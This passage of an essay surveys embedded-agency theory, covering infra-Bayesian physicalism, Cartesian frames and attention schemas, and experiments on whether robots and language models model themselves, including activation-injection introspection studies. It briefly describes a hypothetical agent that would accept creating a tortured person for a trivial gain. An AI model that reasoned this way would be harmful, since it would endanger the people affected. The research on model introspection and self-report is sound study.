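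Suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences and could see a red room, a green room, both (in different branches of its life) or neither. Seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both the best, though the agent may prefer either colour to the other. Death is the worst thing that can happen to such an agent, and if it has several copies, only the best-off one counts. For agents that care about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and creating an extra, separate world can never be bad, however much suffering it contains.

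#### The case against monotonicity

Most people can imagine a world that is worse than nothing. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates the problem with an offer: if the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years, a child will get an ice cream. The agent has no information about the insides of quarks, so it assumes they already contain countless copies of the same torture and no copies of the ice cream. If extra copies of an experience matter less and less, one more torture makes almost no difference, so the agent accepts.

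The post argues that this follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, together with the assumption about copies. Kosoy replied that the conclusion also requires hypotheses under which any computation might be running somewhere. Physicalism includes such hypotheses because they behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world, a property Kosoy conjectures is important for learning. Dropping the assumption about copies would block the argument, but physicalism depends on a strong version of it.

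Another reader objected that pessimism is a good rule only when things are already better than chance would make them. Random changes to a city usually make it worse. But a random explosion in a minefield may clear some of the mines, and someone who deliberately answers every question wrong on a test with five options per question would do better by guessing.

Kosoy and Appel offered several replies. People may not be perfect physicalists, since for most of history they have thought of their minds as special. An agent can never be certain what follows death, so a preference for dying could reflect optimism about an afterlife. Or one could accept the condition. They argued that an AI system with such preferences might still do nearly what its user wanted, since it would usually have no incentive to create bad worlds. This last reply seems weak, because the torture offer gives it such an incentive.

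Kosoy later proposed a "transcartesian" agent, which treats its human user as the privileged observer and doesn't need the condition. This brings back the drawback of bridge hypotheses, but for the user instead of the agent.

#### The revised bridge transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the condition for all physicalist agents, using mathematics by Kosoy. Under the revised bridge transform, a program counts as not running unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must be. For the lamp that ignores P, the transform keeps the set {0, 1} and drops {1}. An agent can now be confident that a program isn't running, so it can have a reason to prevent the program from running.

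The revision gives up an attractive property of the original, that a more informative belief should only rule possibilities out. Suppose the physical world has only one possible state and the agent knows nothing about P. Under the revised transform, the agent concludes that nothing physical depends on P's output. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the only set left is {1}, which means that P is running, a possibility the agent had excluded.

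Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, which would limit what anyone can prove about such agents. The theory's biggest gap is now its lack of results about learning. Any such results will also need assumptions about the agent's body, such as an uncorrupted memory.

### Drawing the boundary in a matrix

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* criticizes traditional models for treating agent and environment as basic and not allowing switches between different ways of dividing up the world. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. One can write a frame as a matrix with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

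Suppose Ann and Ben can each press a button, and an alarm sounds if either of them does. With Ann as the agent, the frame is:

```
                  Ben presses     Ben doesn't
Ann presses       both press      only Ann presses
Ann doesn't       only Ben        neither presses
```

The same four worlds allow other boundaries:

| Agent | Number of agent options | Number of environment options |
|---|---|---|
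| Ann | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Ann and Ben as a team | 4 | 1 |
| nobody | 1 | 4 |

Moving the boundary changes what the agent can do. Ann can make sure that the alarm sounds but not that it stays silent, while the team can make sure of either.

The level of detail matters too. If the worlds record only whether the alarm sounds, three of the team's four options have the same result. Garrabrant and colleagues count options with identical results as one, so the team has two. Ann's and Ben's frames then don't determine the team's frame, because each would be unchanged if a third person could also press the button.

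Garrabrant and colleagues define operations that turn one frame into another. *Externalizing* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, as when the team's frame becomes Ann's. *Internalizing* moves part of the environment's choice into the agent. *Committing* deletes some of the agent's options, so a driver who rules out one road has fewer options but faces the same weather. They prove that every subagent, as they define the term, comes from a larger agent by committing and then externalizing.

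#### What an agent in a frame can observe

In Garrabrant's definition, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of taking the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. Ann can't observe Ben's choice in the matrix above, because she has no option such as "press only if Ben doesn't". She could observe it if the matrix had two more rows, one for copying Ben and one for doing the opposite.

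It follows from the definitions that an agent can't observe a fact that its own choice determines. If Ann could observe whether she presses the button, she would have the option of pressing it only if she doesn't press it, which is contradictory. The contrary agent at the fork in the road created the same problem for forecasts.

An agent can come to control less and observe more over time. In chess, White's first move can't depend on Black's reply. Once White has made that move, one can externalize it, and the agent that makes the remaining moves can observe Black's reply.

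### Whether an option already presupposes a chooser

The mathematics allows boundaries in absurd places. Internalizing the weather gives an agent that chooses whether it rains, and one can write a frame in which the atmosphere chooses whether to trap sunlight. The theory shows what follows from a given boundary but doesn't help to find the right one.

*ACI#6* raises the deeper objection that frames still depend on the idea of choosing. An embedded agent is part of the universe, so it isn't clear what having several options would mean. If the agent is a deterministic program with a fixed input, only one row of its matrix is possible. According to the post, choice is as hard to formalize without dualism as free will is.

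Garrabrant could accept much of this. He presents frames as a way to add a first-person perspective, with choices and uncertainty, to a third-person set of possible worlds. Frames describe a chooser's situation from the inside and don't explain how choosers arise from physics. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) covers his later attempt to model how things depend on one another without assuming agency or belief.

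*ACI#6* tries to describe agents entirely from the third person, using mutual information. This is the number of bits by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and anyone can measure it between any two parts of the world without first deciding which is the agent:

```
memory      =  information shared by A's present state and B's past state
prophecy    =  information shared by A's present state and B's future state
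autonomy    =  A's prophecy about its own future
```

Measuring information in bits doesn't distinguish prediction from control. If it rains on half of all days, a perfect forecast gives one bit of information about tomorrow's rain. A sprinkler timer that is equally likely to be on or off also gives one bit about whether the lawn will be wet, though it controls the outcome.

In this account, an agent is something with a lot of autonomy, and it dies when it loses that autonomy for good. The boundary comes from what the agent learns. An animal may notice that many things get hotter than 1,000 kelvin but its own body never does. It concludes that its body follows extra rules, which it calls goals or emotions. The post compares this to bombers in the Second World War. The bullet holes in the planes that returned were misleading because planes hit in the most vulnerable places never came back.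 Similarly, an animal can watch other bodies overheat but will never have a record of surviving this itself.

This explains why an agent might feel separate from the world without assuming that it is separate. But autonomy seems too broad as a definition of an agent. The detailed surface of a rock today contains a great deal of information about its surface tomorrow, so the rock scores highly although it does nothing. Mutual information also depends on the probabilities of the states, which someone has to supply. And the measure includes all the information present, even if the agent lacks the computing power to use it.

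### Where each approach puts a twin

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how differently physicalism and frames treat the boundary. One can write an agent's rewards against its exact copy in two frames:

```
twin in the environment                     both copies in the agent

              twin cooperates  twin defects
cooperate            2              0       both cooperate     2
defect               3              1       both defect        1
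```

We get the second frame from the first by internalizing the twin's choice and then deleting the two options in which the copies act differently. Defecting is better in the first frame, and cooperating is better in the second. The theory of frames shows that causal and evidential decision theorists use different matrices, but it gives neither a reason to switch.

A physicalist agent has such a reason. Both computers run G on the same input, and the agent's beliefs rule out G giving two different outputs on the same input. It therefore compares only the two outcomes in which the copies act alike, and cooperates. To reason this way, it needs a precise definition of itself, with a known program and fixed sets of possible actions and observations. The boundary between G and everything else is still fixed, even though the agent's place in the physical world is left open.

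When someone multiplies two numbers on paper, the paper can be part of the agent in one Cartesian frame and part of the environment in another. But frames don't yet include probabilities, so they can't represent what the person learns from reading the result. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the paper is always outside the agent. Kosoy and Appel do allow the agent to use an external computer and change its beliefs about mathematics based on the results, as long as it trusts the computer to work correctly.

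## Self-models measured in brains, robots and language models

In a Cartesian frame, the modeller specifies which part of the world is the agent. Nobody does this for a brain or a trained neural network, so researchers have to find out what the system represents about itself. They can compare its self-descriptions with its behaviour, or interfere with the system and see whether its self-descriptions change.

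### A brain's model of its own attention

People often picture awareness as an inner observer watching what the senses deliver. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this picture the Cartesian theater in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Descartes thought the observer was an immaterial soul. Dennett argued that many scientists who reject the soul still assume that everything comes together and becomes conscious in one place in the brain. But an observer inside the brain would need a second observer inside it to see, and so on without end.

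The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed attention schema theory to explain why people believe in such an observer anyway. It has four steps:

1. Attention is a physical process in which signals in the brain compete and the winners get more processing.
2. It is easier to control something with a model of it. The brain uses a rough model of the body to control the limbs, and a rough model of attention, the attention schema, to control attention.
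3. The schema leaves out neurons and competing signals, which are no help in controlling attention. It represents only that attention is on an apple, say, and where it may go next.
4. People rely on this schema when they describe their own awareness. They therefore describe something without physical workings that sits inside them and takes hold of objects.

AIXI cannot include itself in its model, whereas in Graziano's theory the brain leaves out the physical observer because a compressed model uses fewer resources and works well enough.

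In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that the brain builds a model of the whole person, but people don't recognize it as a model because they have no access to the processes that build it. They seem to be in direct contact with a self. Metzinger compares this to looking through a window without seeing the glass, and concludes that nobody has ever been or had a self. His claim is separate from Graziano's, because a model with gaps misleads only a user who mistakes it for the real thing. Someone using a street map, for example, knows that it leaves out the sewers.

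#### Experiments on people

Lenggenhager, Tadi, Metzinger and Blanke (2007) showed people live video of their own backs, filmed from two metres behind, while an experimenter stroked their backs. If the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, people tended to feel that the body in front was theirs. The experimenters then blindfolded these people, moved them away and asked them to return to where they had stood. They stopped about 24 centimetres too far toward the body they had seen. They knew they had been watching a video, so the result fits Metzinger's claim that a self-model continues to shape a person's experience even when they have reason to doubt it. But the experiment did not test whether people think of themselves as physical.

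The attention schema has more direct tests. If awareness helps control attention, people should control their attention less well without it. Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016) flashed cues that people sometimes couldn't consciously see. The unseen cues still drew attention, but attention to them was less stable over time and depended more on how strongly they stood out.

An older result counts against a strict version of the theory. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1999) tested a man whom brain damage had left blind in part of his visual field. Cues in the blind area could direct his attention to a different place, even when he was not aware of them. Some control of attention therefore doesn't require awareness of the cue. Graziano can reply that the theory only predicts that control is worse without awareness.

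Guterstam, Graziano and colleagues (2019) tested whether people have a simplified model of other people's attention. They showed people a paper tube beside a face looking at it, and asked how far the tube could tilt before falling over. People judged that it could tilt slightly farther toward the face than away from it, as if the gaze were holding it up. The difference averaged less than one degree, and disappeared when the face wore a blindfold. This suggests that people model attention as a beam, which is physically wrong but helps them track where someone is looking. The effect is small, though, and it concerns how people model others' attention rather than their own.

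None of these experiments measures what the brain's model of its *own* attention leaves out. The main evidence for these omissions is how people describe awareness, which is also what Graziano set out to explain.

#### Attention schemas in artificial agents

Researchers can give a neural network an attention schema by training it to predict its own attention. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tested how well one network could classify another's attention when either, both or neither had a schema. Networks with a schema were better at judging another network's attention, and their own attention was easier to judge. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues trained groups of agents to work together. The agents did best when the schema helped control attention from one step to the next, though the researchers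 call their results preliminary.

These results support the claim that a model of one's own attention is useful, especially among similar agents. They don't test the fourth step of Graziano's argument, because the networks never describe their awareness.

### Robots that learn the shape of their own bodies

A robot's self-model is easier to check, because researchers can measure its body. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described an early example in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). Their four-legged robot started without knowing how its parts fitted together. It learned as follows:

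1. It made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. It generated several models of its body that could explain the result.
3. It looked for a movement about which these models disagreed, and made that movement next.
4. After 16 movements, it used the best model to work out how to walk.

When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model and found a way to limp. Its self-models were more accurate when it chose movements that would distinguish between candidate models than when it moved at random.

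Later robots from Lipson's group learn their self-models with neural networks. Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019) had a robot arm make about 1,000 random movements, after which its self-model matched the real arm to within about 4 centimetres. The arm picked up objects and put them in a container every time when it corrected itself along the way, but only 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model alone. When the researchers replaced one part with a deformed one, the arm detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed its tasks.

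Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) surrounded a robot arm with five cameras for about three hours. The arm's self-model learned to predict whether its body would occupy a given point in space when its joints were at given angles. The error was about 1% of the arm's workspace. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used only a single ordinary camera. Robots in both studies can detect damage by comparing the body they predict with the one they observe.

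All of these models cover the body and leave out the computer that controls it, as in the interaction loop. They predict where the body will be from a command or a set of joint angles, but they don't predict which command the robot will choose. A robot with such a model could learn that a falling anvil would bend its arm. But even if the model's error fell from 1% to zero, it would have no way to represent an anvil falling on the robot's processor.

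### Whether a language model knows itself better than others do

Language models learn to predict text from a huge amount of human writing, including people's descriptions of their own minds. A model can therefore produce a convincing description of an inner life without using any information about its own internal states.

Researchers test for privileged access, which means knowing something about oneself that an outsider with the same evidence would not know. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example, since you can tell you are hungry without observing your own behaviour.

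#### The 2024 test

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared how well a language model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. They trained Meta's Llama 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same evidence about Llama. Llama then predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The method did not work on longer tasks.

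Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model might do this by simulating its own answer and reading off the feature. The model would then be using information that GPT-4o lacks, but it would only be running the same computation again, without needing to represent anything about its internal states.

Accurate self-prediction also doesn't show whether a system places itself inside or outside the world it models. Self-AIXI and MUPI could both score well on this test, although only MUPI models itself and its surroundings together. To test where a system places itself, we would need a question the two would answer differently, such as whether damage to the system's own hardware would change its later choices.

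#### Explanations that don't need privileged access

Some apparent self-knowledge comes from evidence that anyone could use. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. An early study found that a model could often work out its own temperature from a sentence it had just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asks other models to estimate the temperature from the same sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that models estimated their own temperature no better than that of other models. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was.

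Another problem is that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two were trained on different data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises this objection, and in its tests models showed no privileged access to their own knowledge of language.

#### Results since then

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports the claim that models have privileged access to their own computations. Researchers trained models to explain what a model's internal features represent, how changing its internal state affects its output, and how removing part of its input affects its output. On all three tasks, a model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when the other models were more capable. But models were also better at explaining models similar to themselves, so the advantage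 may come partly from similarity.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained two small models to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, training each once on data about itself and once on data about the other. Training improved the predictions, but each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own.

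The different questions don't fully explain the conflict, because in both studies they were about how a change to the input would affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is not reliable.

#### Preferences that a model learned but never stated

A model might also give a correct report for the wrong reason. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models to see whether their reports and choices came from the same source. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, to make choices for 100 fictional characters, including Gregor Samsa, who was choosing a washing machine. Each character had randomly chosen weights for five features, such as noise and price. The training data included the right choices but never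 the weights.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights. They measured two correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Stage of training | Choices match the intended weights | Stated weights match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had learned the preferences long before it could report them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and by the later checkpoint the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that this let the model's existing mechanisms for describing things use them. They then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. The parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting had an average similarity of 0.34 in the more accurate models, compared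 with 0.08 in the less accurate ones.

This is better evidence of self-knowledge than accuracy alone, because it suggests that the same internal information produces both the choice and the report. But the reports cover only the model's preferences on a character's behalf. People can likewise know they dislike noisy washing machines without having a view on whether their minds are physical.

### Injecting concepts into a language model

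A more direct method is to change a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when the model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an injected thought.

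A trial counted as a success only if the model named the injected concept and had reported the injection before using the word for it. A model that used the word first could have inferred the concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models reported one. These tests predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not apply to current models.

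The experiment resembles Wyeth's example of electrodes in the brain, because the interference bypasses the system's ordinary inputs. A model that detects the interference must have some information about its own processing. Lindsey also requires an introspecting model to represent the state *as* one of its own states, and accepts that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of this.

#### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

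In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer they changed, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. If detection used the content of the injection, wrong guesses should be related to the right answer, but 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models can tell something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this to a well-known theory of how people explain their own behaviour.

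They also checked whether injections simply make a model answer yes to odd questions. At one setting, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes does not fully explain the effect.

If the injection continues while the model answers, it can push the model toward the word directly, which makes the results harder to interpret. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer, the model identified far fewer concepts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also stops the injection before the answer, and finds that models can still detect that there was one.

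#### A change inside or a change outside

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish interference with their activations from an unusual prompt. In a third condition, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when "the text was manipulated" was an answer option, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart.

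Zou, Sun and colleagues reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on an internal change. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what had caused them. But these models often couldn't tell whether the researchers had changed their percepts or their internal workings. This matters for the boundary between agent and environment, because a dualistic agent's model keeps percepts separate from the agent's own workings.

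Language models may do better with pictures. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers showed Gemma-3-27B an image while injecting an unrelated concept. In 34.7% of these trials, the model detected and named the concept without reporting that it could see the concept. It reported an injection in only 0.3% of 972 trials without one.

#### Where the reports come from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma-3-27B detects injections. Features in the later layers produce "no" by default. An injection activates features in earlier layers, which suppress the later features and allow the model to answer "yes".

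Training also affects these reports. Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. Another model became able to distinguish the two kinds of trial when developers trained it to prefer some answers over others. Disabling Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that anything is happening inside it may therefore reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself, and so could a claim to have an inner observer.

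In other experiments, researchers ask the model where the change was, which avoids yes-or-no questions. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text. Three open models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. One or two small components in each model helped select the position. When the researchers pointed these components at a different position, the model usually reported that one instead.

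Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that this task may be easier than it looks. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have released versions from throughout its training. They then trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt:

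| Stage of training | Classifier finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| after 8.4 billion tokens (pieces of text) | 98.3% | 11.1%, the same as guessing |
| finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier was right 37.2% of the time before any training. An alteration leaves a trace that the network carries forward even when its weights are random, and the model only has to learn to detect that trace. The model's accuracy also depended on the layer, falling to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can locate an alteration without having general access to its own computation. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe current models as having only "quasi-introspection", since nobody has shown that these models can form and use a sufficiently complete description of themselves.

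#### Words the model didn't choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more directly about how a system separates its own actions from other events. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had said it, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to say the word was intentional and give a reason for choosing it.

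The inserted word is a case of action corruption. Wyeth's repaired AIXI handles such cases by recomputing what it would have chosen, while Claude seems to check for traces of an earlier intention. For this, Claude needs some record of whether an output was its own, much like the first-order self in Bennett's hierarchy. The record is part of Claude's physical state, and researchers can forge it. But Claude can use the record without representing it as physical, just as people can tell deliberate movements from accidental ones without knowing how their brains do it.
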